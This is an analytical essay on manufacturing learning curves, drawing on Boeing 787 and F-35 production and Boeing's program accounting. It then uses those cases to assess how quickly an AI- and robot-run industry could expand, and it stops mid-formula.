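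In April 1944, Willow Run turned out a bomber every 63 minutes. Ford's tooling made each airplane cheap to build but made design changes expensive, which suits a long run of a stable design. But Ford was still planning to raise output to 650 a month when the government cut its order sharply in favor of the more advanced B-29.

### A rocket that changes every few flights

SpaceX's Starship rocket shows what can happen when a company redesigns a product after only a few units. In 2024 the first version of its upper stage made controlled splashdowns in the Indian Ocean on its last three flights. SpaceX then switched to a redesigned stage with larger tanks and lost the first three in flight, in January, March and May 2025. Another exploded on a test stand in June. The flights in August and October again ended in controlled splashdowns, and SpaceX then retired that version too.

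This record can be checked without relying on the company, because the failures happened in public and the US Federal Aviation Administration required an investigation of each of the three flights. It fits the idea that a redesign destroys experience, since the new stage at first did worse than the old one. But there were too few flights to show how much experience carried over, and the record doesn't include the labor or cost of each rocket. A version that flies only five times is unlikely to pay for itself through cheaper production. It makes more sense as a step towards a later design, provided that failures are tolerable. Starship carried no crew on these flights, though falling debris disrupted airline traffic.

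### When frequent change pays

The way a product's parts depend on one another affects how quickly engineers can improve it. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, studied this with a simple model. Engineers pick a part at random and try a new version, which also changes the cost of *d* − 1 other parts. They keep the change only if the whole group becomes cheaper. After many attempts, the product's total cost follows a power law like Wright's:

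cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γ·d))

Here *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If *γ* is 1 and each change affects only one part, cost falls by 50 percent with each doubling of attempts. If each change affects three parts, cost falls by about 21 percent, close to the aircraft industry's usual learning rate, and with six parts it falls by 11 percent. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate.

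Linked parts slow progress because a random change rarely lowers their combined cost. Suppose each part now costs 0.1, and a new version is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1. A change to one independent part has a 10 percent chance of reducing cost. If three parts have to change together, their new costs must total less than 0.3, which has only a 0.45 percent chance of happening. When some parts are harder to improve than others, the slowest to improve come to dominate the total cost, which then stays level for long periods and occasionally drops steeply.

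In this model, the whole learning curve comes from changes to the product or the process, and none of it from practice at building a fixed design. Redesign therefore does not have to interrupt learning and may be a large part of it. But McNerney and colleagues count attempts at improvement rather than units produced, and they leave out the experience that a change destroys. Including that loss would make it even more important to confine changes to one part.

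If the plant in the example redesigns the whole airplane after the hundredth and loses all its experience, its next 100 airplanes take roughly 1.26 million extra hours. If it redesigns only a part that accounts for 5 percent of the labor, and loses all its experience with that part alone, they take roughly 63,000 extra hours. The second figure assumes that the new part fits the old connections, as new parts usually did on the Model T. If it does not, workers also have to relearn the neighboring parts.

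Small, cheap units are easier to experiment with, because a company can build several versions, test them until they break and discard the failures. It may then find faults before it has made many units that need repair. Fast production shows sooner whether a change worked and spreads the cost of new tools over more units. The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied took only four weeks to recover from introducing a second version. Lockheed built only about 50 of its shortened L-1011s, too few to recover much of what it lost by making a second type.

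## Boeing 787 and F-35 production despite digital design

Many redesigns correct faults that nobody noticed until workers built the product or customers used it. Since the 1980s, aircraft makers have tried to find such faults earlier by modeling each new design on a computer before building it. If this worked completely, the first airplane would be as easy to build as the hundredth, and most of the learning curve would disappear. Boeing designed the 787 airliner this way and Lockheed Martin the F-35 fighter, but both companies still had long and very expensive production problems.

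### What the tools check

A traditional design consists of thousands of separate drawings, and two of them can put a pipe and a bracket in the same place. Ford's trouble with the B-24 drawings came from such conflicts. In a digital design, all the engineers work on one three-dimensional model of the airplane, and software lists the places where parts overlap or a gap is too small for a wrench. After engineers correct the model, machine tools can cut parts directly from it.

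Other software simulates assembly. It moves a virtual part along the path a crane would follow, checks whether anything is in the way, and tests whether a mechanic could reach the bolts.

The fit of real parts is harder to predict, because no part exactly matches its model. Suppose five parts in a row are each typically off by 0.2 millimeters. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the row is typically off by about 0.45 millimeters. If one machine cuts all five 0.2 millimeters too long, the row is off by 1 millimeter. Engineers can calculate either result, but they need measurements of real parts to know which one applies. For a new material or supplier, they may have to guess.

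The value of these tools depends on which hours they remove. Suppose digital design halves the hours for the first airplane at the plant in the earlier examples, from 100,000 to 50,000, but only by removing errors that workers would have corrected by the hundredth airplane anyway. The first 100 airplanes then take 2.72 million hours instead of 3.27 million, a 17 percent reduction. The learning rate drops from 20 to 11 percent, even though the plant needs fewer hours in total.

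### The 777, whose parts fitted

Boeing's 777 is the best case for digital design. It was the company's first airliner designed entirely on computers, and Boeing built a physical mock-up of only the nose. According to the company, the sections of the first airplane lined up to within 0.023 inches, when half an inch had been normal. Boeing had aimed to halve changes, errors and rework, and said it exceeded that goal. It delivered the first 777 to an airline in May 1995, as planned.

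Boeing also reorganized its engineers for the 777, putting designers, production staff and suppliers into more than 200 joint teams. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people talking to one another earlier. Boeing did not publish labor hours per airplane, so the labor saving is hard to judge.

The 777 also had high early costs. Boeing's *Note 1 Significant Accounting policies*, from its 1998 accounts, lists the 777 as one of only two airliner programs with significant production or tooling costs that firm orders were not enough to recover. Airlines had been flying it for more than three years by then.

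### The 787 and the three-day assembly

Boeing launched the 787 in 2004 with a plan that relied much more on the shared model. Suppliers in Japan, Italy and the United States would design and build large sections of the airframe, mostly from carbon fiber, and install the wiring and ducts before shipping them. Boeing's workers near Seattle would then join the sections in as little as three days. A wing from Japan and a fuselage section from Italy would already have been fitted together on a screen. In December 2006 Boeing held a "virtual rollout" that showed the simulated assembly.

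At the real rollout, in July 2007, the airplane was largely an empty shell. Many sections had arrived without their wiring and other systems. Permanent fasteners were scarce, so workers held much of the airplane together with temporary ones that they later had to replace. Boeing delivered the first 787 in September 2011, more than three years late.

Work that a supplier leaves undone takes longer in final assembly. A mechanic who could have stood beside an open section has to crawl inside a closed fuselage, perhaps after removing parts someone else has just installed. This out-of-sequence work probably slows learning as well. If each airplane arrives with different jobs unfinished, crews don't repeat the same tasks, and the experience stock grows more slowly than the number of airplanes built.

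The 787 had faults in both assembly and design. In 2008 Boeing found that workers had installed thousands of fasteners incorrectly, partly because the instructions were confusing. A load test in May 2009 damaged the joint between wing and body at a load that Boeing's computer model had predicted the joint would withstand. The company reinforced the joint and postponed the first flight by about six months.

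The faults that stopped 787 deliveries came to light much later. The digital model specified the right gap between fuselage sections, but the factories had not consistently produced it. Inspectors found gaps that exceeded the limit of 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, and that workers had not properly filled. Boeing halted nearly all 787 deliveries from late 2020 to March 2021, and again from May 2021 to August 2022.

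Suppliers made many of the mistakes, but Boeing had decided how much work to give them. Some suppliers had never designed and equipped such large sections, and Boeing left them some of the detailed engineering it had done itself on the 777. John Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer, warned in 2001 that a company that outsources this much has to do extra work to make sure the pieces fit, and still pays if they don't. In 2009 Boeing bought Vought's South Carolina factory, which made the rear fuselage.

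The 777 and the 787 are roughly comparable because Boeing designed both with versions of the same software, so digital design alone can't explain why one program went well and the other badly. The 787 used a newer material and outsourced more of its design, and its managers set a schedule that left little time to learn how to handle either. Later design changes, such as the stronger wing joint, added to problems that had already begun. The main causes seem to be missing know-how and the decision to outsource the work before anyone had acquired it, although two airplanes are too few to separate their effects.

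### How Boeing's accounts defer the cost of learning

Boeing does not publish the cost of each 787, but its accounts include an indirect measure called deferred production cost. Under program accounting, a company estimates the average cost of all the airplanes it expects to build and charges that average against each sale. Deferred production cost is the amount it has spent above that average on airplanes it has delivered or is still building.

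If a company expects to build 100 airplanes on an 80 percent learning curve and the first costs $100 million, the average cost will be $32.7 million. When the company sells the first airplane, it records a cost of $32.7 million and carries the other $67.3 million as an asset. This balance peaks at about $420 million around the 32nd airplane, when the cost of each new airplane has fallen to the average, and should return to zero with the hundredth.

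Program accounting thus turns an expected learning curve into an asset and makes reported profits depend on a forecast. If the company raises its sales forecast from 100 airplanes to 200, the average cost falls to $26.4 million. At a price of $35 million, the reported profit per airplane rises from $2.3 million to $8.6 million, even without any change in production.

For the 787, Boeing first assumed it would build 1,100 airplanes and raised the number to 1,300 in 2013. The table uses the balances in Boeing's annual reports. The last column is the yearly change in the balance divided by deliveries, which roughly shows how far an airplane's cost was above or below the average.

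| Year | 787s delivered | Deferred production cost at year-end | Change per airplane delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 65 | $21.6 billion | +$88 million |
| 2014 | 114 | $26.1 billion | +$40 million |
| 2015 | 135 | $28.5 billion | +$17 million |
| 2016 | 137 | $27.3 billion | −$9 million |
| 2017 | 136 | $25.4 billion | −$14 million |
| 2018 | 145 | $23.0 billion | −$16 million |
| 2019 | 158 | $18.7 billion | −$27 million |

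The balance peaked at about $28.7 billion in early 2016, after almost 400 deliveries, so the cost of a new 787 took about four and a half years from the first delivery to fall to the program's average. Most of the balance's fall in 2016 came from a decision to count two test airplanes as research expenses.

That timing is close to what an ordinary learning curve predicts. Over 1,300 airplanes, unit cost falls to the average at about the 394th airplane on an 80 percent curve and about the 440th on a 90 percent curve, so the timing is little help in estimating the learning rate.

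Guessing the average cost allows a rough estimate of the learning rate. If the average was between $120 million and $150 million, the cost per airplane fell by about half between 2013 and 2019, while cumulative deliveries grew about tenfold. This implies a learning rate of 18 to 21 percent, close to the industry's usual figure. The estimate includes the effects of cheaper supplier contracts and a shift to larger versions of the airplane, and Boeing revised its forecast of the average cost during this period. Still, nothing in the accounts suggests that digital design eliminated the learning curve.

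The balance was down to $11.7 billion by the end of 2021 because Boeing had written off $3.5 billion when it concluded that the program would lose money, not because airplanes had become so cheap to build. The balance has since grown to $13.9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14.3 billion in March 2026, according to Boeing's *Inventories* (2026), and to $14.4 billion at the end of June, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Boeing expects to recover $2.1 billion of the program's deferred production and tooling costs from orders it has not yet received.

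Boeing (2026) counted 40 deliveries of the 787 in those six months, so the balance grew by about $14 million per airplane. The quarterly figure varied from $30 million in the first quarter to $5 million in the second, partly because the balance includes unfinished airplanes. But after nearly 1,300 deliveries, recent 787s seem to have cost more than the program's average.

Organizational forgetting is one possible reason, since deliveries fell from 158 in 2019 to 14 in 2021, the year Boeing closed the line near Seattle and moved all final assembly to South Carolina. The lower production rate is another. Boeing (2026) described production as stabilizing at eight a month in early 2026, compared with 14 a month in 2019, so the factory's fixed costs are spread over fewer airplanes. In October the company expected to deliver close to 90 for the year, the low end of its target, according to TMTPost's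 *波音下调2026全年交付目标，股价创18个月最大跌幅* (2026), a Chinese business news item. Inflation and higher supplier prices must also have contributed, and the accounts do not separate these causes.

Boeing's *Commercial Airplanes Unit Cost vs. Program* (2026) reports the airliner division's losses under two accounting methods. For the first half of 2026, the loss was $0.9 billion under program accounting and $2.7 billion when each airplane was charged its own cost. Deferred production costs on the 787 and 737 grew by nearly as much as the $1.8 billion difference.

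### Building the F-35 before testing it

Lockheed Martin won the F-35 contract in 2001 with a plan to build three versions on one line in Fort Worth, Texas. The A version uses ordinary runways, the B can land vertically, and the C operates from aircraft carriers. Planners expected the versions to share most of their parts and hoped eventually to complete an aircraft every working day. Designers, suppliers and machine tools would use the same digital model.

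The F-35 program also relied on concurrency, or building aircraft before testing is finished. This gets aircraft to the armed forces sooner and lets the factory and its suppliers start learning early. But any fault found in testing is already present in every aircraft built so far. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called the decision "acquisition malpractice" in 2012. He said planners had wrongly expected modeling and simulation to leave few problems for flight tests to find.

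The effects have lasted. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) examined major variance requests, in which Lockheed asks to deliver aircraft that do not fully meet the contract. Aircraft have averaged about 40 of these requests since the tenth production lot, delivered in 2018. In March 2025, 475 of the 830 distinct problems were still open, and some had been open for 15 years. Officials blamed concurrency for most of them. Many had emerged when parts cracked early, corroded or came loose in durability tests, which reproduce years of use on a real airframe.

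Labor hours nevertheless fell steeply. Lockheed said in 2018 that direct labor per aircraft had fallen by about 75 percent in five years. Cumulative deliveries had grown from roughly 100 to 350 in that time, which is less than two doublings. At a learning rate of 20 percent, that growth would have cut hours by only a third. Much of the remaining decline presumably came from ending the rework and out-of-sequence jobs of the early years. Lockheed was also promoting its falling costs, so it may have chosen a starting point that made the decline look larger.

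### Did three versions slow the learning?

Prices give a less impressive picture. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and Forgetting in the Jet Fighter Aircraft Industry*, estimated learning curves from the inflation-adjusted prices that the Pentagon paid each year for three fighters. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted curves.

| Fighter | Aircraft and years covered | Learning rate | Price of first | Price of hundredth |
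|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18E/F | 554, 1997–2013 | 14% | $299 million | $110 million |
| F-22 | 182, 2000–2009 | 15% | $488 million | $171 million |
| F-35A | 108, 2007–2014 | 9% | $315 million | $169 million |

Bongers suggests that the F-35A's learning rate is lower because one line builds three significantly different versions. Each version in effect has short production breaks while workers build the others. Kleiner and colleagues found a similar effect when McDonnell Douglas mixed DC-9s and MD-80s on one line. If the F-35's shared design saves development money but slows learning, whether it costs less than separate designs depends on how many aircraft the Pentagon buys.

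The explanation is plausible, but the estimate supports it only weakly. It uses eight yearly prices, all from the program's early years. When Bongers adds a time trend or the number of aircraft bought each year, the effect of experience is no longer statistically significant. With both added, the price seems to rise with experience. Experience is usually hard to separate from time and scale, and such a small sample makes it harder.

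Prices also differ from costs, because the government negotiates prices and a contractor can accept a thin margin on early aircraft to win support for the program. The F-35A's fitted curve starts at almost the same price as that of the F/A-18E/F, an older and simpler fighter, and far below the F-22's. By the hundredth aircraft, the fitted prices of the F-35A and the F-22 are about the same. The F-35A's low learning rate may therefore reflect a low starting price, which could have come from good digital preparation or from early underpricing.

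Building several versions should also mainly raise the curve, not flatten it. In 2016 the general in charge of the program said that the three versions had only 20 to 25 percent in common. Suppose a line builds them in equal numbers and a quarter of the experience with each carries over to the others. Each version then has half the experience stock that a single version would have, and on an 80 percent curve it needs 25 percent more labor. That percentage is the same at the hundredth aircraft as at the thousandth. The learning rate falls only if the mix changes or if switching between versions disrupts work.

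Bongers counts only the F-35As bought by the United States, leaving out foreign orders and the other versions, and concludes that the true learning rate must be even lower. But if the omitted aircraft grew in proportion to the ones counted, leaving them out would not change the estimated rate.

The study's estimates of forgetting are even less reliable. They imply that the F/A-18E/F line retained only 7 percent of its experience from one year to the next, and Bongers concludes that the F-22 and F-35A lines retained none. The estimated retention rate for the F-22 is 2.5 a year, which is impossible because it is above 1. Its standard error is 5.5, so the estimate is compatible with keeping all of the experience as well as with losing it. Forgetting this fast would also be hard to distinguish from an effect of the production rate.

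### Late deliveries after a thousand aircraft

By 2025 the program had delivered more than 1,100 F-35s, but even with that experience, deliveries were still late. Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late. GAO puts the average delay at 238 days, up from 61 the year before. All 123 engines from Pratt & Whitney were also late, by an average of 155 days.

The main cause was Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion package of new computers, sensors and software. Its central processor went into production with an immature design, so the supplier delivered too few and some were faulty. Test pilots found that the software did not start reliably. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for a year, until July 2024, while Lockheed kept building and parking them (Defense One, 2025). Lockheed knew how to build the airframes but could not deliver them because one new part of the design didn't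 work. After the pause, the Pentagon took 174 aircraft that were not ready for combat, mostly for training, and withheld about $5 million for each.

Parts shortages were the other cause, and these did disrupt the factory. In February 2025 the last stage of the line was short of more than 4,000 parts, twice the historical average, and had no room for 52 aircraft that were waiting for some of them. The new computer package accounted for about 1,600 of the missing parts. Lockheed itself was responsible for some of the delay, because it makes a flap for the front of the wing that had been holding up production since 2023. GAO criticizes the program for planning to buy up to 153 aircraft a year when its contractors could not keep up.

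A larger fleet also competes with the production line for parts. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, partly because of a lack of spares. TechRadar's *800 F-35 airplane fleet struggles to justify its $1.6 trillion price tag* reports that a 2025 Lockheed study identified 48 components, including the canopy, that suppliers could not make in sufficient quantities. Many suppliers serve both the factory and the repair shops, so each F-35 delivered adds to the factory's experience but also to demand for the parts the factory needs.

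A changing design combined with concurrency is the best-supported explanation for the F-35's troubles. It accounts for most of the variance requests and the main delay of 2024. Suppliers' limited capacity comes next, and managers made that worse by ordering more than suppliers could support. Missing know-how on the assembly line seems less important than it was for the 787, since Lockheed had recently built the F-22 and kept the F-35 line running throughout.

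### What simulation can replace

GAO recommends more digital design, including digital models that developers can test in simulation before they commit to hardware, and does not think that digital design failed on the F-35. If the program had tested the processor more thoroughly in this way, it might have found some of the processor's faults before aircraft began to accumulate.

The T-7A jet trainer, a more recent aircraft that Boeing designed with the Swedish company Saab, offers evidence for both optimists and skeptics. Boeing credits digital methods with cutting assembly hours by 80 percent. No published data supports that figure, but sections that fit the first time are consistent with what happened on the 777. The first T-7A flew about three years after design work began. Tests then revealed problems with the ejection seat and with the aircraft's behavior at steep angles. The program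 fell years behind schedule, and Boeing has lost more than $1 billion on it.

Simulation can find faults in the digital model of a product, such as two parts that overlap, without anyone having to build the parts. It is much less dependable when the answer depends on facts that nobody has measured, such as how much a new supplier's carbon-fiber sections vary or how soon a bracket will crack. Someone then has to make and test real parts, though not necessarily complete airplanes, and the results can improve the next simulation.

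Building more units does not automatically reveal manufacturing defects. Boeing had delivered almost 1,000 787s before it halted deliveries over gaps in their fuselages. Boeing could have found the gaps on the first few airplanes by measuring the joints more carefully.

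## How fast an AI-run industry would gather experience

Production histories like those of the 787 and the F-35 are the basis for an argument that AI could not expand industry quickly, however capable it became:

1. An AI-run industry would lack much of the know-how that today's factories depend on.
2. It could get that know-how only by producing.
3. Producing takes time.
4. Its growth would therefore be slow at first.

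*Factories Learn and Forget*, an essay by a former production engineer at Toyota, gives an example of the missing know-how. When new models launched, plastic bumpers sometimes came out a slightly different shade from the metal panels, even with identical paint. Engineers ran trials until the colors matched, but the results ended up in emails, spreadsheets and their memories, and the next launch partly repeated the work. An AI system that learns from written records would find little of what the engineers learned.

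An essay in American Affairs defends the second step, arguing that an industry can't work out lost production knowledge from first principles and has to regain it through hard work. Whether that is right depends largely on why the know-how is missing from the records. *Tacit Knowledge and Future Work Debate*, a 2019 talk by an MIT political economist, uses a dictionary definition of tacit knowledge as what people get from personal experience and not from teaching or books. For knowledge of that kind, the second step is nearly true by definition. But the former Toyota engineer suspects that much so-called tacit knowledge consists of experimental results that nobody recorded, and a factory could start recording them.

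Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't follow, because an industry that produces quickly also gathers experience quickly. How slow the start would be depends mainly on how long output at first takes to double and how much each doubling lowers cost.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated both quantities in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assumed today's physical technology, plentiful AI to run it, and robots that AI can control as well as people control their bodies.

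One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value consisted of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, though building factories faster would also cost more. The final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

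Their other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, at the pace of a very productive worker, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories, and doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories in weeks. After allowing for this and for savings on human engineers and managers, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year. Elsewhere in the appendix they put the initial doubling time at "a few years", so one year is not a firm figure.

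If robots and other machines become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar looked up how many doublings of output it has taken to halve cost elsewhere. They found 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and about 3 for the whole economy, and concluded that 1 to 5 was likely for robots. That range corresponds to learning rates between 50 and 13 percent. The aircraft industry's 80 percent curve, a learning rate of 20 percent, is in the middle at 3.1 doublings.

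The figure for the whole economy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on cumulative research spending rather than units produced. Applying it to robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. That may happen, but the gains would then come from research, not from learning by doing.

### When growth would run away

The following is arithmetic, not a forecast. Let *N* be cumulative output as a multiple of its starting value, and suppose that cost halves every *n* doublings. If output would double in a year at the initial cost, then

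dN/dt = 0.69 · N · N^(1/n)

The number 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the continuous growth rate that doubles something in a year. The factor N^(1/n) is the gain from lower costs, and it reaches 2 after *n* doublings. The solution is

N = (1 − 0.69 · t/n)^(−n)

The bracket shrinks to zero when *t* equals *n*/0.69, or about 1.44*n* years, and *N* becomes infinite. With *n* = 3, this happens after 4.3 years. The first doubling takes almost 11 months, and each later one takes 79 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 4.3 years.

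Real output can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before then. Davidson and Hadshar used animal populations as a guide to the highest possible growth rate. A rat population can double in about six weeks, and a fruit fly population in days. With *n* = 3, after 3.8 years output would have grown about 650-fold and would be doubling every six weeks.

These estimates assume that experience accounts for the whole fall in cost. If experience and time contribute equally, as the wartime records suggest, experience must double twice as many times to halve cost on its own, and the runaway date is twice as far off.

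| Doublings to halve cost | Learning rate | Runaway growth if experience explains the whole fall | Runaway growth if experience explains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 29% | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 5 | 13% | 7.2 years | 14.4 years |

The last column leaves out progress that comes with time alone. If costs also fell by 5 percent a year regardless of output, the 8.7 years would become 7.2. Forgetting would raise costs by a fixed percentage, which would be smaller the faster output grew.

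Learning makes less difference in the early years. After 4.3 years, an industry that learns half as much as the one in the table's third row has grown 64-fold, while one that learns nothing has grown 20-fold by doubling every year.

The starting point matters more, because the time until runaway is proportional to the initial doubling time. If inexperience made output take four years to double at first instead of one, growth with *n* = 3 would run away after about 17 years instead of 4.3. Anyone who thinks inexperience would slow an AI-run industry therefore has to show that its first factories would perform badly, not just that it would have a lot to learn.

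### Yearly doubling without any learning

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) arrives at nearly the same speed without assuming any improvement. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds.

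Suppose an industry has machines worth $100 that produce goods worth $100 a year. Of this, $30 goes into materials and $10 replaces worn-out machines. The other $60 can become new machines, so the stock of machines grows at a rate of 60 percent a year and doubles in about 14 months, provided someone operates the new ones.

With hundreds of industries, each needs the products of many others. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first article in Binder's more technical series on the subject, looks for the mix of industries that can all grow together at the highest common rate. If nobody consumes anything, the condition is

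x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here *x* lists each industry's output and *g* is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, *A* gives the materials it uses, *D* the worn-out capital it replaces, and *B* the capital it needs. John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible *g*.

If labor is free and equipment runs as much as it does now, *g* is 0.61 a year, so doubling takes about 14 months. Paying for robots and computer chips to replace the workers lengthens this to 15 months. Running the equipment for longer hours would shorten it, while construction delays and poorer ores would lengthen it. If owners reinvested only half of output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what it produces.

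These rates apply once the economy has shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift from the present American economy, which produces too few machine tools and too many consumer services for rapid growth. Binder tracks energy output, because everything requires energy and power plants take a lot of capital. In the model, energy output first doubles in roughly four years, then doubles again in about two. Growth would therefore be slower at first than later, even if AI had all the know-how it needed.

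### The know-how inside the 2017 tables

Binder's method includes much past learning but leaves out future learning. How much steel a machine maker bought in 2017 depended on how well its workers avoided scrap, and how much its equipment produced depended on how well they kept it running. The method assumes that the machines replacing these workers do equally well from the first day.

He partly acknowledges this. In a comment on Part 1, he says he is assuming that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is complete. In Part 2, he concedes that construction may take longer at first, while automated techniques are "still being learned". He leaves the size of the effect to future work, but his results for longer delays give some idea of it. With equipment running around the clock wherever possible, energy output takes 4.1 years to double if new capital takes an average of half a year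 to become productive, and 5.6 years if it takes an average of one year.

How much missing know-how would slow growth depends on what inexperienced machines waste. Wasted labor would matter least. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, which is roughly like needing ten times as many of them, Binder's doubling time would lengthen from 15 months to just over two years. By comparison, the plant in the earlier examples took only 4.4 times as many hours for its first airplane as for its hundredth.

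Wasted equipment time is more serious. If the $100 of machines in the one-industry example produced only $50 of goods a year, $15 would go into materials and $10 into replacements. That would leave $25 for growth, and doubling would take 33 months instead of 14. If the machines produced only a seventh of their original output, replacements would use up everything left after buying materials, and the industry could not grow.

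Learning curves for labor hours therefore exaggerate the likely penalty. At Calship, for example, hours per ship fell much further than cost. The melt shop that nearly doubled its output with almost the same furnace is a bigger problem for Binder's estimate, because a newcomer with identical equipment might have started at half the output, and that kind of loss slows growth most.

An AI-run industry could also exceed the 2017 averages. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* cites government data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of a typical manufacturing industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of the measured gap, since the rest reflects things like location and pricing. That gain is smaller than the melt shop's, so it would not fully offset an equally poor start.

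An AI-run industry would probably not have to start without experience, though. Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. AI would then take over working factories still staffed by experienced people, much like the second shift at the car plant, which matched the first in defects from the beginning. A company that had to start without such people would be in a position closer to Ford's when it was working from faulty B-24 drawings.

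A shortage of experienced people could also limit growth. Binder argues that having a few tasks only humans can do would not stop growth, because workers replaced by robots elsewhere could take them on. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is reasonable for tasks that people learn in a few weeks, but less convincing for skills like shipbuilding, which takes three to five years of training.

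Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Similarly for know-how, the tables show what machines could achieve if they matched the workers of 2017, but contain no evidence about how soon they would.

### How fast people could expand robot production

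In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI examine how quickly companies could make more robots with ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers, rather than with AI in charge. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubt this trend will last, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

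Output has kept growing since, but nobody knows exactly how fast. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a Chinese industry group's count for the first half of 2026, but not how the group counted shipments. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a total little more than half as large. According to Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, production is running ahead of proven demand, and the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply. Building a robot that dances at a trade fair gives its maker more experience in building robots, but it doesn't show anyone how to run a factory with them.

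The time it takes to build new factories is one limit on faster growth. Denain and Rivière think that, with unlimited money, a robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant could take as little as 6 months. Another limit is a shortage of reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every reducer now produced went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

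They looked at wars to see what a sudden surge in demand might do. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock, and the doubling time that the later factor implies.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
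| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière think that if a similar shock came at the end of 2027, producing 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be plausible, and 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. Binder's model, which assumes full automation, reaches about 20 million robots in its fourth year. So for the first few years, an estimate based on human managers and real suppliers is not far from one based on input-output tables.

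Experience would accumulate quickly even in the human-run expansion. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in early 2025. If the total reached 10 million by the end of 2030, cumulative output would double between six and seven times, and on an 80 percent learning curve the cost of a robot would fall by about 77 percent.

The wartime figures are also evidence that inexperience doesn't have to keep growth slow. American fighter output grew 2.8-fold a year while plants were hiring people who had never built an airplane. But this growth relied on car factories, steel, power and machine tools taken from the rest of the economy. An economy that doubles as a whole can't draw these resources from elsewhere, so it also has to expand the industries that gather experience most slowly.

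### How one slow component holds back the rest

On an 80 percent curve, a producer halves its hours per unit by about the ninth unit. A robot factory might reach its ninth robot on the first day. A company that builds power plants one at a time, at three years each, would take 27 years to finish its ninth. It could build all nine at once and finish in three years, but none of them would benefit from lessons that emerge only when a plant is complete.

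The runaway calculation can include parts of a machine whose costs fall at different rates. The runaway date is then 1.44 years multiplied by the average *n*, weighted by each part's share of the initial cost. Suppose parts that make up 90 percent of the initial cost halve in cost every 2 doublings, and the rest every 10. The average *n* is 2.8, so growth runs away after 4.0 years, compared with 2.9 if every part halved in cost every 2 doublings. After ten doublings, the slower parts make up almost two-thirds of the remaining cost. If their cost never fell, growth could never exceed ten times its initial rate, and output would always take at least five weeks to double.

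A physical shortage can do more damage than a high cost. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. A humanoid robot, for example, can't walk without reducers, however cheap its other parts are. Davidson and Hadshar similarly warn that a single type of capital with a poor experience curve and no good substitute could hold back growth.

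Computer chips are the most disputed candidate for a bottleneck. A reader of Part 1 argued that chip production might be one because it is very complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that building more plants at once would make up for the long wait. The small share doesn't settle the matter, because a cheap part can still be essential. As for the wait, Part 3 itself says that not even AI could eliminate the time a new chip plant needs to move along its learning curve and increase its yield, the share of its chips that work.

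Construction time also limits what lower costs can achieve. If new capital takes *L* years to start producing, the growth rate *g* satisfies

g = a · e^(−g·L)

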